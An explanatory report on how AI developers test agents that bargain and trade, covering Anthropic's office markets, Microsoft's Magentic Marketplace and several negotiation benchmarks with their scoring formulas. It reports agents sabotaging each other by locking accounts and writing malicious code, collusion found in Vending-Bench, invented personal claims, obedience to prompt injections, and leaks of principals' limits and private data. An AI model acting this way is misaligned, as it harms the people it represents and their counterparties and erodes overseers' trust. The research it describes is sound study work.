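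In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), published by Google DeepMind, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents are on course to form their own economy. They expect it to move too fast for people to supervise and to be so closely connected to the human economy that a crash in one could spread to the other. They would rather people designed this economy deliberately, and they suggest, for example, auctions that share out resources fairly and ways to establish whom an agent works for and who is responsible for it. The paper is about how to steer such markets safely. It is conceptual and does not test how Google's Gemini models bargain.

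When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it advertised the model's first place on Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation. That record stood until Anthropic reported a higher balance for Opus 4.6. Google presented the result as evidence of long-term planning and did not say in the announcement whether Gemini got good prices from its suppliers.

OpenAI's best-known test in this area is MakeMePay, which it included in system cards from 2024 and early 2025. One model plays a con artist and tries to talk another into handing over money. OpenAI used it to measure the risk that its models could manipulate people. Nothing is for sale in the test, so no deal could benefit both sides.

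OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever customers use the model with tools. This monitoring might catch an agent lying to a seller, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had paid too much. OpenAI has no well-known bargaining evaluation. The lack of one would fit its commercial position, since the shopping protocol it helped create has no step for counteroffers.

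Alibaba's work is the most closely connected to a product, since its employees tested FishBargain to improve a service for sellers on Xianyu. As far as is publicly known, Alibaba does not routinely run that test or CommerceAgentBench when it releases new Qwen models.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, promoted its GLM-5 model in February 2026 with a Vending-Bench 2 result, much as Google had done. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other leading Chinese developers, are not known to have run any bargaining tests. Meta now sells AI tools that help merchants deal with customers, but its well-known negotiation research predates the current market for agents.

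### Teams of agents with one owner

Developers also test how agents work together, and they have a strong commercial reason to. A software company might put 40 agents on one program and want them to share the work, report honestly and not undo one another's changes. These agents all work for the same company, so they have no surplus to divide and no need to hide their reservation values. When agents negotiate a contract between two companies, by contrast, each side has something to gain at the other's expense.

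Most of the "multi-agent" testing in Anthropic's system cards is about teamwork. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each have a chapter on groups of agents that search the web or write software together. For Opus 5, Anthropic also had another Claude model review a draft of its alignment assessment. The reviewer objected that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, since it could pass on their claims to users without checking them. Anthropic plans to include such settings in future. That should make teams of agents more reliable, but the plan doesn't include testing how Claude bargains with an agent representing someone else.

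The Frontier Red Team's August publication includes both kinds of work. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. Anthropic already scans open-source software with separate agents, so a better way of organizing them would be immediately useful.

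The team also tested whether an agent could work out which of its sources was lying. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout would lie, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. Newer models coped better with the liar. A buyer's agent that hears about a rival bidder needs the same kind of judgment, although it may have no other source to check the claim against.

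Agents with the same owner can also fight. The team told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. When their work interfered, the agents took it for sabotage and fought back by locking out each other's accounts and writing malicious code. The test was based on behavior that Anthropic had seen in real use. No company wants its own agents to do this, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce some kinds of conflict even if nobody buys a negotiation agent. However, the owner can end this kind of dispute by correcting the agents' instructions, while two firms that disagree about a price have no common owner who can do that.

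### Which explanation fits the record

If customer demand for bargaining led to these tests, the tests should be tied to products, repeated with each release and used in sales, and they should measure something customers would pay for, such as the price an agent gets. FishBargain fits this description well. Vending-Bench fits in part, because Anthropic repeated it for several models and Google and Z.ai used it in their marketing. But its score depends on many skills besides bargaining, and the buyers Google had in mind may have wanted only an agent that could stay on task for a long time.

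The training of Opus 4.7 is better evidence of commercial interest than any published test. Curiosity is a poor reason to train a flagship model in business skills, or to try again after the first attempt made the model less honest, though it might be reason enough to run a simulation. Anthropic evidently wants Claude to be good at business, and it counted Opus 4.8's weaker negotiating as a loss. At least one leading developer therefore cares about the skill, but it's unclear how much of that interest comes from customers who want an agent to haggle for them.

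Meta's and DeepMind's earlier work looks like the product of academic curiosity, which would lead to occasional papers about games with invented stakes, whether or not there was commercial demand. Curiosity can't easily explain why researchers moved from board games to restaurants and secondhand snowboards around 2025, when companies had begun to release agents that could shop.

Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace look most like economic research. They asked who gains, whether markets stay fair and what governments should do, and they reported results that were awkward for companies selling agents. Commercial demand still partly explains the work, because both groups expected agents to be trading in these markets soon. But they were responding to that forecast, not to a customer's request for a better negotiator. Economists may move on once they have answered their question, so this kind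 of research may not provide the new results that a sales team needs for every model.

A developer motivated by safety would test for lying, collusion and sabotage, even when these are profitable. The Frontier Red Team's experiments fit that motive, and so does Anthropic's decision to give up some business skill for honesty. The alignment findings from Vending-Bench have a more mixed origin, because Anthropic learned about its model's collusion through a test of how well the model could run a business. This example is encouraging for anyone hoping that commercial tests will help prevent conflict, but the discovery depended on Andon Labs reading the transcripts as well as the bank balance.

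Publicity probably played some part too. Anthropic described at length how one participant in Project Deal had his agent bargain as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and how another's agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself. Andon Labs, a young company, gains attention when it catches a famous model cheating. But a company seeking only publicity would not need to assign models to participants at random or use statistical controls, and Project Deal did both. Such a company would also have more reason to run a new experiment each time than to repeat the same test at every release.

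Developers may have several of these motives at once and may not state them all. Still, economic and safety research explain more of the published tests at Western developers than demand for bargaining does. The commercial explanation is strongest for Alibaba, which runs marketplaces where people haggle, and for Anthropic's training in business skills. Companies may also run private tests for their customers, which would not appear in the public record. In the short public description of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic promised a new standard in coding, finance and the sciences but did not mention bargaining.

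## Marketplaces that developers built to watch agents trade

In many bargaining tests, researchers pair two agents and tell them what to bargain over. In a real market, an agent also has to find someone to deal with, choose among offers and work out what its principal wants. Anthropic and Microsoft have built markets in which agents do all of this. Anthropic's two experiments, Project Deal and Project Swap, used its employees and their belongings, while Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace used invented customers and businesses.

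### One office market, run four times

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade for them. Each person first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they had to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. It also gave each person a $100 budget, paid out afterward as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

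The market was a channel in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Software called on the agents in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's item or close a deal. The agents wrote in ordinary language, with no fixed format for offers. Nobody could step in once trading began, and no agent checked with its principal before agreeing to a price.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings in each. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a little over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about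 all four, and then met to exchange the goods.

### What the better model was worth

Running the market several times let Anthropic compare prices for the same item. Comparing one person's sales with another's would be misleading, because one may own a snowboard and the other a mug. If a lamp sells for $22 with an Opus agent and $18 with a Haiku agent, and a mug sells for $6 and $4, the differences are $4 and $2, so the better model is worth $3 on average. Statisticians call this a fixed-effects comparison because it removes the effect of anything about an item that stays the same across markets, such as lamps costing more than mugs. Anthropic also adjusted for some markets having higher prices overall, and it estimated the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model together to avoid confusing them.

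Anthropic compared sales of the 161 items that sold at least twice and found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a seller gap that large about 3 percent of the time and a buyer gap that large about 1.5 percent of the time. The median item sold for $12, so each gap is about a fifth of a typical price.

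The gap was much larger for some items. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it and for $65 when an Opus agent did. That $27 difference is ten times the average effect, so it is a poor guide to what most people gained or lost. The $65 sale also involved little hard bargaining. The buyer's agent opened by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference.

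The bargaining over a lab-grown ruby helps show how the stronger model earned more. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several agents bid the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Opus did better by starting higher and by having more than one bidder. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences could affect its averages. If Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the $2.68 advantage overstates how much better they haggled. The principal gets the same money either way, but a developer trying to improve an agent would want to know which skill produced it.

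People with Opus agents also made about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents, in markets where the average person made between five and six. Perhaps the better model found worthwhile trades that a weaker one would miss, or it reached the good trades first and left fewer for everyone else. The totals point toward the second explanation. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the other three averaged 199, compared with 186 in the all-Opus market that counted. Unless the second all-Opus market was unusually busy, the markets that included Haiku agents did not produce fewer deals.

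The price advantage came at someone else's expense, so it would disappear if everyone used Opus. When Opus agents sold to Haiku agents, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus agents sold to each other. Much of this gap probably reflects differences in the goods, because switching the buyer's model changed the price of the same item by only $2.45.

A developer who wanted better results in a market like Project Deal would therefore concentrate on the user's share. The developer could teach the agent to open with a higher price when selling and keep its budget private when buying. Anthropic also recorded the lowest price each seller would accept, which a developer would need to see how much further an agent could have bargained.

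### People with weaker agents did not notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals their Opus agents made, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but Project Deal's survey showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin flips would give a split at least that uneven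 about a third of the time. People may have a slight tendency to recognize the better agent's work, but the difference was far from obvious even when they could compare the results.

Some participants may have noticed the difference and not minded. The rankings covered everything a person's agent had bought and sold, and someone who badly wanted a board game could reasonably prefer the market where they got it, even if they overpaid by $3. Participants also had little to lose, since the price gap adds up to about $14 over five or six deals, and Anthropic had given them the money. The same percentage gap on rent or a used car would be a painful amount, but people would still need to know what a better agent could have achieved to notice the loss.

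*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, lists greater inequality among the risks of agent markets, and Project Deal suggests how it might arise without anyone cheating. People with less money could use cheaper models, lose a little on each trade and see no reason to switch. Anthropic says this possibility needs more research, since a one-week market can't show whether such losses add up. A company that sells both cheap and expensive models also has mixed incentives. It can use the result to recommend the expensive model, and it will get few complaints about how the cheap one bargains.

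People without any agent could do worse still. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, who asked AI assistants to choose between comparable products or academic papers, some described by people and others by language models. The assistants favored the descriptions written by models more than human judges did. Before bargaining begins, a buyer's agent may therefore pass over a seller who wrote their own listing.

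### Telling an agent to be tough

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent because they were trading with coworkers. Others wanted theirs to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared those participants' results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their starting prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could also easily be chance.

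Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. For buyers, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The published figures imply a margin of error of almost $4 either way around those 56 cents, so aggressive buyers might have saved $3 per item, more than buyers saved by having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from their colleagues in what they owned or how much they wanted to sell it.

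"Be tough" may also be a poor instruction, because it doesn't specify when the agent should walk away. More specific instructions can have large effects, as the level of patience did in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. In Project Deal, the sellers who named higher asking prices got more money, though they may have had better things to sell. Tournaments between agents with many different instructions test negotiating style more fully.

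### Trading books

Anthropic then ran a more controlled experiment with books, described in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

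People who trade books have no sum of money to divide, as they would when arguing over a price. Suppose Ana has a thriller but would prefer Ben's history of Rome, and Ben would prefer the thriller. A swap makes both better off. The hard part is discovering that the swap is possible, because each agent needs information about the tastes of the person it represents.

To measure this knowledge directly, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared the result with the agent's own ranking for that person. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

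But small errors about each person can prevent many trades. If all pairs are equally hard to judge, Ana's agent has a 61 percent chance of knowing that she would prefer the history, and Ben's agent has the same chance of knowing that he would prefer the thriller, so the chance that both know is only 37 percent. Otherwise, at least one agent would see no reason to make a swap that would please both people. Real agents probably do better when someone has a strong preference, because strong preferences are more likely to come up in a chat.

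Anthropic found that the agents traded well once they were in the market. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. An agent may be unsure what a deal is worth to its principal, so two agents could be completely honest with each other and still miss a good trade. In the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed, by contrast, each party knows what the object is worth to it and has reasons to hide that value.

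The same problem arose in Project Deal, where one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had judged his taste so accurately from so little information, but the agent would have avoided the purchase if it had asked him a single question.

After reading about Project Swap, a developer would probably work on match quality. The agent could ask better questions at the start, check with its principal during the trading or, with permission, look at the principal's past purchases. These changes would increase the total gain from trade, whereas most of the price advantage in Project Deal came at the other party's expense. They would also appeal to people who want an agent mainly for convenience, as long as answering its questions took less effort than doing the trading themselves.

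Because Anthropic had everyone's rankings, it could also score new rounds of trading without asking the participants again. It reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because Anthropic varied the instructions itself and repeated the trading often enough to even out some of the luck. The result still depends on which instructions it tried. Anthropic could use the same books and rankings to test whether each new Claude model trades better than the last.

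### Friendly traders and small sums

Project Deal's success is weak evidence about how an agent would cope with a company trying to profit from its mistakes. The participants were colleagues, who are unusually easy to trade with because they have to keep seeing each other afterward. One told Claude that it was important to be thought of as nice. They were also volunteers from an AI company, who may have been better than most people at explaining what they wanted and more forgiving of odd results. Anthropic says that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

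The low stakes probably made agreement easier too. People were selling things they wanted to be rid of, usually for less than $20, and buying with a budget they had received for taking part. Someone negotiating a year's rent would set firmer limits, which could lead to more impasses, and might refuse to let an agent sign without asking, which would slow the process down.

Both of Anthropic's markets also had only Claude agents. Agents with similar training may agree easily because they share ideas about what is fair, such as meeting halfway between two offers. An agent from another developer might open much lower or refuse to meet halfway, and neither experiment shows how Claude would respond.

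Testing a whole market can reveal behavior that testing one agent at a time would miss. Baronchelli describes research in which he and his colleagues rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as a partner. The groups settled on shared names by themselves, and a group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had that preference individually. He also recalls two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs tracked each other's prices in 2011 and raised the price of a textbook about flies to more than $23 million. Each program might have looked harmless if tested alone. Because such behavior depends on which agents interact, a market of Claude agents can reveal only the habits that Claude agents develop among themselves.

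Agents in Project Deal also made false statements that didn't affect any price. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online. The outing went ahead and nobody was harmed. But if an agent selling a car invented a move abroad next week, the buyer could draw the wrong conclusion about how badly the seller needed the money. Neither the sale price nor a fairness rating would reveal that the agent had made it up.

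### Restaurants that reply first

Unlike Anthropic's markets, Magentic Marketplace uses models from several developers and includes businesses that try to mislead their customers, but it has no real people or belongings. Microsoft's experiments included 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented and each with its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or home-repair contractors.

An agent could search the market, send messages, propose an order, pay or check for new messages. In Microsoft's example, a customer wants empanadas, agua fresca and free parking. The customer's agent doesn't know at first which restaurants offer all three or what they charge, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. The agent may have to ask about parking because a business may not put every detail on its website. Microsoft expects the ease of asking questions like this to be one of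 the main benefits when both sides have agents.

Microsoft's main measure was consumer welfare, which is what customers' purchases were worth to them minus what they paid. A meal worth $30 to a customer who paid $20 adds $10. Because Microsoft had invented the customers, it could calculate the best result they could have achieved. But the measure excludes what the businesses earn. Negotiating $5 off a meal raises the score as much as finding a meal that the customer values $5 more, although only the better meal increases the combined gain of the customer and the restaurant.

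The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search system gave them an ideal selection of businesses, but their results got much worse as the market grew. All the models were far too quick to accept the first proposal. Microsoft found that this gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality.

Accepting the first proposal weakens a buyer's position in any negotiation. A customer in a market with 300 businesses has bargaining power mainly because they can go elsewhere. An agent that doesn't look further never learns what another business would have charged, so it can't use a cheaper offer to get a better price. If many customers used such agents, restaurants would do better to invest in faster replies than in better food. Anthropic has a similar worry and predicts that companies may compete for the attention of AI agents in ways that don't benefit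 the people those agents represent.

The remedy might simply be to tell the agent to wait for several proposals before it pays. That would help the user without requiring deception or much toughness, and it would help the better restaurants, which currently lose customers to competitors that answer first.

Microsoft then let some businesses cheat. They claimed awards they hadn't won, made up satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or sent prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest prompt injections. Under prompt injection, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b (also from OpenAI) and Alibaba's Qwen3-4b, sent all of their payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses that merely invented awards or popularity.

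These models and GPT-5, which Microsoft also tested, are now old, so the rankings are a poor guide to the agents people use today. Newer models aren't necessarily safer in every respect. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was easier to scam than its predecessor. The software is public, so any developer can repeat Microsoft's experiments with a new model.

Someone building an agent for customers would obviously prioritize protecting it from manipulation. An agent that ignores invented awards protects its customer's money and keeps honest restaurants from losing business to dishonest ones. If enough customers had such agents, businesses would gain less by lying. But someone building an agent for sellers could use the same results to learn which lies work on which models.

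## How negotiation benchmarks turn a deal into a score

Most negotiation benchmarks are simpler than the markets that Anthropic and Microsoft built, and a few formulas cover most of their scores. For a sale in which only the price is open, let b be the most the buyer would pay, s the least the seller would accept, and p the price they agree on:

- Deal rate = number of deals ÷ number of negotiations
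- Seller's profit = p − s, and buyer's profit = b − p
- Joint surplus = seller's profit + buyer's profit
- Seller's surplus share = (p − s) ÷ (b − s), and buyer's surplus share = (b − p) ÷ (b − s)
- Rounds to agreement = total rounds in successful negotiations ÷ number of deals

When the talks fail, each side's profit is zero, and so is the joint surplus.

The price cancels out of the joint surplus, because (p − s) + (b − p) = b − s. The two shares therefore always add up to one, so a higher average share for one side means a lower average share for the other. In the earlier bicycle sale, a price of $90 instead of $70 moves a third of the surplus from the buyer to the seller, but together they still gain $60. When price is the only issue, agents can raise the joint surplus only by closing worthwhile deals that would otherwise have failed.

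Some benchmarks also penalize delay by multiplying the gains from a deal by a discount factor, γ, once for each round after the first. A deal reached in round t is therefore worth γ^(t−1) times its original value. If γ is 0.9, a $30 profit in round three counts as $24.30.

### Three sellers with ten bicycles each

Suppose three agents each try to sell ten bicycles. The seller will accept no less than $40 per bicycle, and each buyer will pay no more than $100. Agent A sells all ten at $70 each. Agent B holds out for $90 and sells only seven. Agent C sells nine at $80.

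| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Seller's share per deal | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| Seller's total profit | $300 | $350 | $360 |
| Buyers' total profit | $300 | $70 | $180 |
| Joint surplus | $600 | $420 | $540 |

A has the best deal rate and the largest joint surplus, B has the largest share per deal, and C makes the most profit. Someone with ten bicycles to sell would want C, while a marketplace that wants buyers to return might prefer A.

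B's lead is the least useful because the share per deal leaves out the sales that fell through. An agent that sold one bicycle for $99 and lost the other nine sales would have a share of 98 percent and a profit of $59. Counting each failed sale as a share of zero fixes this and gives averages of 50 percent for A, 58 for B and 60 for C, the same order as their profits. The orders match here because every bicycle offers the same surplus. If one sale had a surplus of $60 and another $6,000, both would count equally in an average of shares, but total profit would depend almost entirely on the second.

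Rankings of real models also depend on which score is used. Researchers at the payments company Visa had models compete against three simple pricing programs for 24 customers with hidden tastes (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won 76 percent of the sales and earned $1,936. Claude Opus 4.6 won 68 percent but earned $2,976, because it charged more per sale. These agents set prices without haggling, but they faced the same choice between more sales and higher-priced ones.

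Suppose C got its $80 by telling each buyer about a rival bid that didn't exist. Every number in the table would stay the same. If an honest C would have sold the same nine bicycles at $70, it would have earned $270 and come last on profit, so the lie moved it from last place to first. The lie might also have reduced the rounds to agreement, if worried buyers accept sooner. A test's designers can check for the lie more easily than anyone in a real market, because they know whether there was another bidder.

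### Scores for the agent's own gain

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a model bargains over one price for up to ten rounds. The opponent is a fixed program whose limit, urgency and attitude (from conciliatory to aggressive) are hidden from the model. A language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Every model tested plays the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no price would suit both sides.

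When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one more than 93 percent of the time, so the deal rate hardly separated them, but their shares of the surplus did. Counting failures as zero, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 69 percent of the surplus, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro ranked twelfth with 52 percent. Doubao closed 99.9 percent of the possible deals and Opus 99.3 percent, so the simulated opponent received about 48 percent of the surplus against Doubao and 30 percent against Opus. Although Doubao ranked much lower, the two sides' combined gain was very slightly larger with it than with Opus.

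The opponent's rules also affect which bargaining style does well. According to the TERMS-Bench website, the opponent exploits agents that concede quickly and gives ground to those that hold firm. It can walk away only after several rounds, and only from an offer beyond its own limit, so an agent doesn't risk losing a deal just by being unpleasant. But stubbornness alone did badly. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that gave up 1 percent of its remaining room with each offer, and it captured 27 percent of the surplus, compared with 39 percent for a rule that gave up 30 percent each time.

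The benchmark separately reports several other measures, including how accurately a model estimates the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude. Grok 4.20 made the best estimates but came ninth on surplus share. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate in every round, it closed only 1 percent of the gap between its own results and those of an ideal strategy. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in negotiations over several issues. The models could mostly work out what the other side wanted but didn't use this to plan their concessions. A good final price may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would bargain in less familiar circumstances.

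All 13 models also did worse when the opponent's messages revealed its attitude than when they were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues think models concede too much to a warm opponent and react badly to pressure. A company selling negotiation agents would want to correct this, but teaching a model to disregard friendliness might also make it slower to recognize a sincere offer to cooperate.

The ranking is fairly stable across different goods. Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with figures for 831 Amazon products, and the order of the 11 models they retested stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. The top of the ranking changed more when models made 50 purchases in a row, starting with $100. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 finished with the most money, $443, and Opus 4.6 was second with $416.

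A buyer may care about more than price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score only the buyer, in a benchmark called AgoraBench that simulates nine kinds of market. Their formula, MERIT, is:

MERIT = 1.01 × buyer's surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match

The price reduction is the difference between the seller's opening price and the final price, divided by the difference between the opening price and the seller's cost. The match measures how closely the description of the item bought resembles that of the item wanted. If a buyer gets the bicycle they wanted and the opening price was $120, the score is 2.16 at a final price of $70 and 1.60 at $90.

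Oh and colleagues chose MERIT's weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better. MERIT predicted their answers better than profit did, scoring 0.80 to profit's 0.68 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The respondents cared about getting the right product.

The price reduction is a less convincing part of the formula. If the seller had opened at $200 instead of $120, a buyer who paid the same $70 would score 2.33 instead of 2.16, although the purchase was no better. A higher opening price can also lead the buyer to pay more. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, and $432 when the seller opened at $520.

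In eight of the nine markets, either party may misrepresent facts such as a product's quality. This tests whether a buyer can cope with a dishonest seller, but MERIT does not penalize the buyer's own lies. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score, 1.38, while GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the most deals, 88.5 percent. Both models are now several generations old.

Developers can also train an agent to maximize a score for its own gain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that, after such training, captured more than twice as much surplus as much larger models.

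### Scores for the joint gain

If a contract has terms besides price, the joint surplus can vary between deals. Benchmarks usually measure efficiency as the joint surplus divided by the largest joint surplus the parties could have achieved. In the earlier bicycle example, delivery next week produced a surplus of 60 and delivery today produced 75, so choosing next week is 80 percent efficient.

AgenticPay, a benchmark by Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, rewards deals that are both efficient and evenly split. It has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. The same model plays every buyer and seller, and the agents negotiate terms such as the length of a lease as well as the price. The main score is:

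GlobalScore = 0.99^(t−1) × (10 + 80 × 4 × buyer's fraction × seller's fraction + 10)

Each fraction is that side's gain divided by the largest possible joint surplus. The two tens are bonuses for reaching a valid deal. A failed negotiation scores about −2.6. A bicycle sold at $70 in the first round scores 100, one sold at $80 scores 91, and one sold at $90 scores 64. When the delivery date can also vary, a $70 sale with delivery next week scores 71, and an $80 sale with delivery today scores almost 100.

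If agents A, B and C closed all their deals in the first round, their average GlobalScores would be 100, 44 and 82. AgenticPay also has a SellerScore, which replaces the product of the two fractions with the seller's fraction alone. On that score, A and B would each get 60 and C would get 66. A developer could therefore choose A or C, depending on which score it used.

C's lie would lower its GlobalScore, since selling the same nine bicycles at $70 would have scored 90. But an honest seller who reached $80 through patience would lose just as many points, and a seller who lied to raise the price from $50 to $70 would gain points because the split would become more equal. GlobalScore discourages lopsided deals, which removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't measure honesty.

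Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest GlobalScore, 42.3 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8. The agents agreed on poor contracts that left 33 to 43 percent of the possible surplus unclaimed. Low deal rates don't explain the scores, because no model ran out of time in more than 8.2 percent of the tasks. At most 8.9 percent of any model's agreements were both close to efficient and reasonably even. Claude came close to full efficiency most often, in 21 percent of its agreements, but many of those deals heavily favored one side.

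People also miss some of the possible joint gains. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from business school courses and compared models with MBA students. In one exercise, a candidate and an employer negotiate several terms of a job. Twenty-three pairs of students achieved an average of 87 percent of the possible joint surplus. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, GPT-5 achieved 96 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 percent.

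The researchers then added software that had each model keep track of what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. Opus 4.5 rose to 90 percent, and no model still did significantly worse than the students. This is encouraging for conflict reduction because it suggests that developers can get larger joint gains without training a new model. But the result comes from a single exercise in which both sides used the same model and planning software.

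Liang and Xu's supply-contract study shows how much the choice of joint score matters. The agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of negotiations and, when delay carried no penalty, achieved 95.4 percent of the possible surplus. They scored much worse once the experimenters penalized extra rounds, because they took 2.98 rounds on average against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25.

Fewer rounds don't always mean better bargaining. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds on average and achieved 98.9 percent of the surplus, while the least capable took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91 percent. The more capable models seem to have used the extra time to find better contracts. Benchmark designers also choose how heavily to penalize delay. AgenticPay takes off 1 percent for each extra round, so a deal reached in the third round loses about 2 percent compared with one reached in the first. Liang and Xu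 used a much larger penalty, which they describe as a stress test, not an estimate of the real loss from waiting. For agents that exchange offers in seconds, AgenticPay's small penalty may be more realistic.

### Scores for keeping to the user's limits

An agent can get a good price and still betray its principal, for example by revealing a medical condition to win sympathy. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) borrows duties from agency law, which covers what someone such as a broker owes a client. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and secondhand sales. Each agent learns its principal's limit, a range of offers it must ask about before accepting, and some private facts. In 30 percent of the scenarios, the principal tightens the limit partway through.

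The main score is the percentage of scenarios that end in "faithful success", which requires the agent to make a deal within its principal's limit if one is possible, and no deal otherwise. The agent must also get approval when the principal requires it, and keep the limit and private facts secret. The opponent follows a script. If the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and refuses to move.

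A simple program that Liu wrote to behave carefully reached faithful success in 92 percent of the scenarios and captured 70 percent of the available surplus. When he had the program add one sentence stating its limit, it captured none of the surplus. Language models reveal their limits without being told to. In one scenario, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B was seeking a refund from an internet provider for a client who would accept as little as $145. It asked for $165 but added that the client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and the provider paid $145.

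That was still the best of the 17 models Liu tested, with faithful success in 75 percent of the scenarios, compared with 6 percent for the worst. Models that made more deals also tended to be more faithful, with a correlation of 0.90, so the deal rate would rank the models reasonably well. But it would be a poor reason to trust any particular agreement, because 48 percent of all agreements broke at least one duty.

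The most common problem was usually that agents revealed their limit, which they did in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. They made a deal beyond it in 1 to 26 percent. TERMS-Bench, PieArena and Liang and Xu's study all check whether agents accept terms worse than their limits, but that check alone would miss most of these failures. Agents also obeyed prompt injections in 5 to 57 percent of the scenarios that contained them. One agent gave out its client's passport number and home address for a fake "compliance" check.

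Liu's opponent is deliberately harsh. Today's models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so in practice an agent that reveals its limit may lose less than the whole surplus. Liu tested only open-weight models, the largest of which has about 120 billion parameters, and ran most of them without extended reasoning, so the leading commercial models might do better.

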